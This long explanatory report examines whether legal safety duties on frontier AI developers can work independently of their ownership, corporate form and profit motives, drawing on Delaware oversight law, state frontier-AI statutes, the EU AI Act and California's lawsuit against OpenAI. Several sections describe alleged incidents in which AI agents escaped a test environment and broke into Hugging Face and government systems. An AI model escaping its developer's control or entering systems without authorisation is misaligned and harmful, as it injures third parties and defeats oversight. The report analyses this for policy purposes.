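# Whether safety obligations on AI developers can be separated from their commercial structure

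## What it would mean to separate safety duties from commercial structure

Governments have begun to put legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. These duties include testing models for dangers, publishing the results and preventing serious harm. The companies differ a good deal in who owns them, who controls them and where their money comes from, and lawmakers can either ignore those differences or try to shape them. People in AI governance still disagree about whether safety duties can work while the law leaves ownership, control and profit alone.

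Suppose a developer has finished training a model and has promised it to customers on the first of the month. Its investors have put in billions of dollars and expect sales, and a rival is about to release something similar. A safety test of whether the model can break into other people's computers needs three more weeks, so someone has to decide whether to delay the launch.

If the law requires developers to complete a safety test before release, every company has to wait for it, but the people deciding on release are in different positions at different companies. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation can halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by campaigners who opposed the company's original plan to restructure. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has warned investors that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay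 or abandon opportunities even when shareholders lose by it in the near term, as NDTV Profit reported in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The directors of an ordinary company may also wait, since an unsafe launch can be bad for business, but nobody there has to hold a power designed to stop a release. Even with a legal duty to complete the test, people must still judge how hard to test, which result counts as a pass and what to do about a worrying one, and investors' impatience could influence those judgements.

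"Safety obligation" here means a legally enforceable duty on an AI developer to prevent, assess, disclose or limit serious harm from its models or its development work. A company's own promise counts only if some law lets somebody enforce it. Google's motto "Don't Be Evil" had no legal force even though it appeared in the prospectus for the company's 2004 stock market listing, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. But California sued OpenAI in November 2026 partly on the ground that the company's public assurances about safe testing misled people. If the court agrees, ordinary law on deceptive business practices will have given a voluntary assurance legal force.

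"Commercial structure" means a developer's corporate form, owners, controllers, sources of money and position in the market. Corporate form, the legal type of the organisation, can change while the others do not. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had the same founder throughout its changes of form. It became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in April 2023. It dropped that status in May 2024 and was still claiming it in court a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI's conversion in October 2025 changed a different part of its commercial structure. It removed the caps on investors' profits, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained, and left the nonprofit in control.

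### Shareholders, boards, fiduciary duty and nonprofits

A share normally carries both a claim on a company's profits and a vote in choosing its directors, but a company can separate these by issuing classes of shares with different voting power. SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI in 2026, has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. Based on the October share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, Class B makes up about 39% of the shares and 87% of the votes.

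A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, but leaves daily work to managers. Power over a company is therefore often the power to choose its directors, which works more slowly than the power to give orders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its board, but NDTV Profit found nothing in the prospectus that lets the trust dismiss the chief executive directly. To hold back the launch, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time.

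Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company or purpose they serve. In an ordinary American company, that mostly means serving the shareholders' financial interest. Courts give directors wide discretion in everyday business, so a board that delayed a launch by three weeks could usually defend the decision by citing the company's reputation. The duty constrains directors more when they want to refuse a large sum for reasons unrelated to shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in an interview carried by Boston 25 News. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by rejecting it, even if they thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC)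 must balance shareholders' returns, a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company's conduct affects, which is meant to give them room to refuse.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn money but must spend it on a stated purpose, and in return it usually pays no tax on its income. Its directors owe their duty to that purpose, and state attorneys general can sue them for straying from it. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) likens OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit in 2015 to a contract with California and Delaware to pursue its mission. The form limits how much money a nonprofit can raise. By 2019, according to Frazier, OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for frontier models, and they set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit.

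A nonprofit that owns a business also has an interest in profit. The OpenAI Foundation held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its directors can stop a launch, but the foundation becomes richer if the launch succeeds.

### Coverage, content, enforcement and compliance

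A developer's commercial structure may affect four aspects of a safety duty: whom it binds (coverage), what it requires (content), how the state enforces it (enforcement) and whether the developer obeys it (compliance). California's dealings with OpenAI provide an example of each.

One way to separate a safety duty from commercial structure is to define whom it binds without reference to the developer's business. In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's unfair competition law and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community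 at large. The state argues that AI companies must develop their products safely "like any business". Because both laws are general, it could bring the same claims against a division of an advertising company. A statute that applied only to developers above a certain revenue would be different, because its coverage would depend on a fact about the developer's business.

The content of a safety duty can depend on a developer's commercial structure. The clearest example is a clause in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), one of the agreements that preceded OpenAI's conversion. It requires the company's board to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. That duty makes sense only for a company that has both shareholders and a mission, whereas a duty to finish a test before release would be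 the same for any developer.

Enforcement can be only partly separated from commercial structure, because the effect of a fine depends on the developer's money, while the effect of a court order to stop unsafe testing depends on it much less. California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It is uncertain how a court would count violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Counting each incident as one violation would bring the penalty to a little over $200,000 for each defendant, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size but might put a small laboratory out of business. Counting by misleading statement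 or by affected user could make the penalty far higher.

A developer's structure also affects who can enforce its safety duties. OpenAI's nonprofit holds charitable assets, which the state supervises, and this gave California power over the company that it lacks over Meta or Google. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions on the use of those assets and on the priority of safety. Other obstacles to enforcement have little to do with ownership. California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators the full list of incidents, and a nonprofit laboratory could also refuse.

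The argument about profit usually starts with compliance. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he is right, commercial pressure explains why a company that knew the danger took too few precautions. No court has ruled on the claim, and an OpenAI spokesperson said in October that the company had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. Even a ruling for the state would not establish that the company's commercial structure was to blame, because OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control. A finding that it put growth first could mean either that this unusual form was too weak to resist commercial pressure or that engineers in a hurry cut corners under any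 owner.

The same duty can therefore depend on commercial structure in some respects and not in others. California's suit rests on laws that impose the same requirements on businesses of every form, but the effect of its fines depends on the defendant's wealth, and the state attributes OpenAI's alleged failures to growth. Under a revenue threshold, by contrast, sales determine which developers the law covers, but all covered developers might face the same test and the same inspector.

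Lawmakers decide whom a safety duty covers and what it requires when they draft the statute. They can write one that never mentions owners or profits, and in that sense separation is plainly possible. Enforcement and compliance depend on things that drafting alone cannot fix, such as what inspectors can see and what managers stand to gain by cutting a test short. Two people who disagree about whether safety duties are "separable" may both be right, if one means the wording of the law and the other means its results. To answer the question, one has to specify the duty, say whether the issue is coverage, content, enforcement or compliance, and estimate how much dependence on commercial structure matters there.

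### The main developers in December 2026

Legal form is a poor guide to who controls a company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but different bodies choose their directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company's trust elects a majority of its directors, and a single special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

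Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies in form, and one person dominates the voting at each. Elon Musk has held more than 82% of SpaceX's votes since its June listing, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). Meta planned a new class of non-voting shares that would let it raise money without reducing Mark Zuckerberg's voting control, but has paused the plan during a shareholder lawsuit, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

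| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | Investors' capital; sales, mostly to businesses |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority; the co-founders' votes decide the rest | Sales of AI services; investors' capital |
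| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a for-profit company | Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet's revenue, mostly from advertising |
| Meta | For-profit company | Mark Zuckerberg, through voting control | Advertising |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit Texas corporation | Elon Musk, whose Class B shares elect the majority | SpaceX's sales, including rent for computing capacity; share sales |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | For-profit company, part of Alibaba Group | Alibaba Group, the parent | Alibaba's online retail and cloud sales |

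The money column needs some care, especially Anthropic's entry. The company's value reached $2.01 trillion at the start of trading, and The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) described it as unprofitable and hungry for cash. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read its prospectus and called it profitable. The two descriptions are based on different measures. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, looked at cash. In the first half of the year, $3.9 billion more came in than went out, and the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. By either measure, sales cover most of Anthropic's current expenses. But they do not cover the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz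 estimates it has committed to spend on computing, which gives the company a strong reason to keep its launches on schedule.

OpenAI, too, now gets most of its revenue from business customers, and its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for a stock market listing in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian report of a Reuters story. In July OpenAI gave seats on its boards to the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

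A table of owners also leaves out the business that rivals do with one another. SpaceX's AI division brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that came from renting out computing capacity to customers that included Anthropic and Alphabet, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Renting from a competitor is part of a developer's commercial structure, but a description of its board would not show it.

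### Three positions and the facts that divide them

Some people hold that lawmakers should impose the same safety duties on every frontier developer, whoever owns it, and enforce them firmly enough that the owner's motives stop mattering. Others would build the duties into the company's corporate form and its directors' obligations. Frazier, for example, has proposed a federal charter under which a single authority would approve the structure of frontier laboratories. A third group argues that developers competing for customers and capital will resist any duty, so the law has to change the market they compete in. These positions share some premises. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its development alone, which could support either uniform rules or changing the market.

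Much of the disagreement is over three questions of fact. The first is whether a regulator or a court can tell if a developer has taken the precautions that matter most, or only if it has filed the right documents. The second is whether ownership and profit pressure changed how safely firms in older industries behaved when the same rules bound them all. The third is whether an unusual corporate form has led any AI developer to act differently from competitors with ordinary ones. Lévesque, a legal scholar who compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks it has not, and that all three end up choosing money over mission when the two conflict.

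## The case for duties that bind every developer whatever its ownership

If Lévesque is right about Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, lawmakers have a reason to stop relying on corporate form and impose the same safety duties on every developer. Supporters of this approach can accept that owners influence how a company behaves, as long as inspectors and courts can outweigh that influence.

The people a dangerous model may hurt are often neither customers nor shareholders of its developer. Hugging Face had no vote at OpenAI, and its engineers would have faced the same intrusion if the agents had come from Meta or a university. How securely a developer must contain a model depends on what the model can do, so a nonprofit whose model can break into other people's computers must contain it as securely as an advertising company would.

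Lawmakers already impose safety duties on other hazardous businesses, whoever owns them. American food manufacturers must write a safety plan that identifies hazards and sets controls for them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes similar duties in aviation and nuclear power. Makers of aircraft software must document their work throughout the software's life so that regulators can audit it. Nuclear operators that fail to take adequate security measures are liable even for harm that third parties cause. Firms may be tempted to save money on safety, which is a reason to have such rules rather than an argument against them. But the rules can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while still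 formally complying.

Companies can also escape a duty tied to corporate form by changing their form. Of the six developers compared earlier, only OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. A duty on such corporations alone would not cover Google, Meta, SpaceX and Alibaba, and it would give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to convert. xAI gave up its benefit status in 2024 and continued developing AI. A legislature could prevent such escapes by making one form compulsory for all frontier developers, as Frazier's federal charter would, so this objection applies only to duties that a company can avoid by choosing a different form.

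### What two former directors concluded from OpenAI

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to favour government regulation after sitting on the board of OpenAI, a company designed to govern itself. McCauley joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, and its directors had no fiduciary duty to increase shareholders' profits. In November 2023 both voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. TIME recounted that Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

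Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had thought OpenAI's structure worth trying, and they argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. They wrote that even well-meant self-regulation would be unenforceable without outside oversight, so governments had to play an active part.

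OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not control whether investors and employees, whose money and work the company needed, would stay. Staff can threaten to leave for a rival if a board delays a launch for testing, but that threat is weaker if the law requires every developer to run the same test.

This is one episode, though, and Toner and McCauley were on the losing side of it. Editor & Publisher's *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency* reports their claim that Altman's long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of safety protocols. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, rejected that account and said they had commissioned an external review. If one executive's conduct was the main problem, the episode is weaker evidence about profit than Toner and McCauley thought. It also doesn't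 show whether a regulator would have done better than they did.

### General law that already applies

Courts can hold a developer responsible without any statute on AI. One route is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. American courts often judge what is reasonable by an industry's customs and standards, but a whole industry can be careless. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice in 1932, but a court still found that the tug's owner had breached its duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

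Lawyers often write this comparison as B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the three-week delay in the earlier example would cost the developer $50 million, and skipping the test would add a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss to other people. The expected loss is $100 million, so a reasonable developer would wait. A nonprofit facing the same figures would have the same duty to wait. But nobody knows P with much confidence for a new model. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $10 million, and a reasonable developer could launch without the test.

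Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can help a court decide whether a developer was negligent. A judge might, for example, treat the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as evidence of reasonable practice. But a negligence case still needs a victim who sues, and the victim can recover no more than the developer can pay.

Under public nuisance law, a public official can ask a court to order dangerous conduct to stop, without waiting for each victim to sue. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A developer can violate it by misleading the public about its testing, even if no accident follows.

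Several states have turned to laws of this kind. City & State PA (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They complained of the company's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure that its products were safe, without saying which was to blame. The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI under nuisance and consumer-protection law, and wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the state calls reckless conduct as founder and chief executive. At least eight states were already suing over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

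### How outside law becomes a board's own duty

A law that binds a company also changes what its directors owe the company. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and the Delaware case that best explains the connection involved Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015 the company sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. A shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety.

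Chief Justice Strine (2019), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, took the shareholder's allegations as true because the case had not reached trial. According to those allegations, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found problems at Blue Bell's plants from 2009 onwards, such as condensation dripping into cartons. In 2014 the company received ten positive tests for listeria. Managers knew about the tests, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of listeria until February 2015, two days after the first recall. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

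The directors replied that Blue Bell was a regulated company whose plants were inspected by the government, whose employees had safety manuals, and which outside auditors occasionally visited. This did not persuade the court, because nominal compliance with the regulations showed that managers were following certain standard requirements, but not that the board had any way of learning about danger. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks, and must then pay attention to the information it produces. A director who makes no such effort acts in bad faith and breaches the duty of loyalty.

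This is a low bar, because courts ask whether the directors tried and seldom whether they succeeded. Strine noted that a Delaware court had dismissed a similar claim against General Motors' directors even though customers had died. The company had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the shareholders argued that it should have been better. In *Marchand* itself, the court only allowed the shareholder's case to go ahead.

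Directors who do monitor compliance are still not allowed to have the company break the law for profit. Robert Rhee, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, treats knowingly breaking the law as a form of corporate bad faith separate from failed oversight. His example is Massey Energy, a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine exploded in 2010. Shareholders alleged that its leaders had a deliberate business plan of disregarding safety regulations. Directors could not defend such a plan by showing that it made money for shareholders. Gold explains in *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law* that directors can be disloyal even when they intend to benefit their corporation.

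Duties that bind every developer would matter to a board deciding whether to launch on schedule. If no law requires a safety test, directors who cut it short have made a business judgement, and a court will usually defer to them. If a statute requires the test, directors who knowingly skip it breach their duty of loyalty to the company, however much the launch would earn. A director who wants to delay the launch then doesn't have to persuade colleagues that safety is worth more than the lost sales, because the board can't lawfully launch until the test is done.

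Directors' duty to monitor AI risk depends mostly on other laws the company must follow. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, which applies this duty to companies whose AI systems improve themselves, warns that Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor pure business risk unless they ignored warning signs in bad faith or the company broke the law. After hackers used the software company SolarWinds to reach thousands of its customers, the courts dismissed the shareholders' claim because it alleged no specific facts showing bad faith. California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, gives claims against an AI company's board a stronger basis. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk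 by May 2026, so how much stronger is still a guess.

Ownership still matters when someone tries to enforce the duty. Directors owe it to the company, so a shareholder usually has to sue on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company rather than to the people its product hurt. A change of owner can also end the suit. In *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, a Delaware judge wrote that the shareholders' detailed allegations would have stated a viable claim. The judge dismissed it, without finding that the directors had behaved properly, because the shareholders had lost the right to pursue it when another company bought Massey.

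A company can also incorporate outside Delaware. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules on directors do not govern its board. Even in Delaware, oversight claims against directors rarely reach trial. Yehonatan Shiman, also writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors in July 2025 may have been the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to do so.

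### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The case arose from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased, and about 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. It disclosed the incident on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot", the L.A. Times reported.

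As part of the unfair competition claim, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state says the company instead deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The claim also covers the agents' unauthorised entry into other organisations' systems, including Australian government websites in June.

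In the nuisance claim, California argues that OpenAI's unsafe development, training and testing endanger businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could argue that its tests are valuable because developers have to find out what a model can do before they release it. The state would presumably answer that OpenAI could learn the same things in a more secure environment.

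California wants a court order that would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The order may matter more than the state's other demands, which are penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits, and the return of any money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition.

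OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also says it has published technical and independent reports on the incident. The objection to being singled out has some force as a complaint about fairness, since a lawsuit reaches one company at a time, but it is weaker as a defence. The tugboat case suggests that a common failing can still be negligent, although California has not pleaded negligence. Other laboratories may also have identified the problem in their models without letting it reach other people's computers.

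These are all still allegations. Bonta repeated in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no ruling or further filing.

California sued an AI company even though the industry helps to fund the state. The L.A. Times reported that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped to turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is mildly encouraging evidence that governments will enforce safety duties against rich developers.

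### A commercial motive that the state need not prove

Bonta attributes the attack to OpenAI's commercial, growth-first culture, but California could win both claims without proving that such a culture existed. The unfair competition claim depends on whether OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading, and the nuisance claim depends on whether the testing endangered the public and whether the harm outweighed the benefit. The state could bring the same nuisance claim against a university laboratory that had lost control of the same agents. It could also bring much the same claim about misleading assurances, provided the laboratory's work counted as a business practice.

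Motive and structure could still affect what OpenAI pays, but they don't change what the law required of it before the attack. Under California's Business and Professions Code, a court setting a penalty may consider, among other things, how wilful the misconduct was and the defendant's net worth, so proof that managers knowingly put growth first could increase the penalty. California is also suing both a nonprofit and the company it controls, so together they could pay $5,000 for each violation, while a single company would pay $2,500.

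The suit is good evidence that a state can frame a serious safety claim without relying on who owns the developer. It is harder to say whether such claims make developers safer. Both laws were in force in July, and according to the complaint OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but it still lost control of its agents. Perhaps the law was too vague to deter anyone. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, so its managers had no earlier court judgment to worry about, and a win for California would give every developer one. But if Bonta is right about the culture, managers took a risk they understood because they were in a hurry. They would still be in a hurry under a court order for better monitoring, and the state would have to keep checking that they obeyed it.

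OpenAI's reply does not settle which explanation is better. If every major laboratory struggles to control its agents, OpenAI's unusual structure is probably not the cause, which favours one rule for all of them. But the major laboratories also compete for customers and capital, so competition could explain a shared problem equally well.

California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment would directly bind only the two OpenAI organisations. A legislature has to write a statute to require a specific precaution from every developer before anything goes wrong, and then decide which companies count as developers.

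## How current laws use revenue, size and organisation

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute on frontier developers, and they define the term in almost the same words. A company becomes a frontier developer, and takes on duties under these laws, when it starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a large frontier developer and has additional duties.

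California acted first, in September 2025, with SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. The original version covered developers based on their computing costs. The rewrite replaced that test with the $500 million revenue line and lowered the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules under it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which goes further than the other two states' laws by making large developers pay for a yearly independent audit (Levi,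 Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it also acknowledged that their models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

### What the three states require

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. All three statutes define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.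 The model must do so in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control.

A large developer must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, and it must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

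None of the three statutes specifies which tests a developer must run or which results should stop a launch. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such ban.

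A developer with three weeks of cybersecurity testing left and a launch promised for the first of the month would have to wait under these statutes only if its own framework committed it to finishing the test. It could also rewrite the framework to remove that commitment. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, so customers might be using the model before the public learned that the company had lowered its standard. The duty is worded the same way for every large developer, but each developer decides most of what its framework requires, and impatient investors can influence what it is willing to promise.

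### Nonprofits, universities and owners

No state exempts nonprofits. New York and Illinois explicitly include them by defining a "person" to cover associations and any other nongovernmental organisation. New York does exempt the Empire AI research consortium, as well as accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists this among the differences from SB 53. Illinois has no such clause, though a state university could argue that it isn't a nongovernmental organisation.

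The revenue test is hard to apply to nonprofits. None of the statutes defines "gross revenues", so it's unclear whether a laboratory funded by $600 million in donations would count as large. The test also excludes money from investors, so a company that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lower tier, even if it had trained the most capable model in the country.

Ownership matters because a developer's revenue total includes the revenue of its "affiliates", meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total, and Alphabet's counts towards Google DeepMind's. The revenue of a minority investor without control does not count. The rule is sensible, since a laboratory inside a rich company can afford a compliance department, but a sale of the developer can change its safety duties even if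 its model and staff stay the same.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current ownership disclosure statement on file. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who holds an interest of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so Anthropic's stock market listing in November will have shortened its list considerably. Elon Musk reportedly owns 48.4% of SpaceX but casts most of its votes. If "interest" means a share of the company's value rather than of its votes, SpaceX might not have to name him. Both states require developers to disclose their ownership but don't regulate it, and the disclosures may not show who is in control.

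### Europe's lower threshold and larger fines

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers all providers that put a general-purpose model on the European market, "whether for payment or free of charge" and whatever their revenue. Each provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Models built solely for scientific research are exempt, whoever builds them.

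One exemption depends partly on whether a developer makes money from its model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide the documentation or the information for other companies. But according to the Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, a developer should lose this exemption if it charges for the model or otherwise monetises it, for example through paid technical support. If two companies released identical small models, the one that monetised its model might therefore have paperwork that the other avoided. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so monetisation makes no difference to these requirements for frontier models.

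Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone is about $1 billion. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, though an earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, set the same amounts. A legislature that wants a fine to hurt a rich developer as much as a poor one has to tie the fine to the developer's wealth.

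### Two developers with equally capable models

Suppose two independent companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The models are equally good at breaking into other people's computers, and both companies sell access in all three states and in Europe without publishing the weights. One company had revenue of $600 million last year and the other had $50 million. Once every provision is in force, they will have these duties:

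| Law | Developer with $600 million | Developer with $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; safety framework; risk summaries; anonymous reporting channel for staff. Fines up to $1 million per violation | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days. No fine in the penalty clause |
| New York, RAISE Act | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; safety framework; risk summaries; list of owners; share of the regulator's costs. Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. No fine in the penalty clause |
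| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and an anonymous reporting channel for staff | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. No fine in the penalty clause |
| EU AI Act | All duties for models with systemic risk. Fines up to about $18 million | The same duties. Fines up to €15 million |

The penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. If the smaller company's model escaped and injured someone, the company would have to tell California within 15 days, but the penalty clause sets no fine for failing to do so. The attorney general might use the unfair competition law instead, since it has no revenue threshold. SB 53 also bars every frontier developer, including the smaller company, from retaliating against safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. Even so, the smaller company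 could ignore most of its duties at little risk.

In Europe the position is nearly the reverse. Both companies have the same duties, but the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. That would be about a third of the smaller company's revenue and 3% of the larger one's.

The smaller company would become a large developer in all three states if Alphabet bought it, even though its model would be no more dangerous. Its duties in Europe would stay the same, but the possible fine would grow with its new owner's turnover.

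### Enforcement so far

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 is fully in force. Large developers in Illinois must file their disclosure statements from January 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements do not take effect until January 2028.

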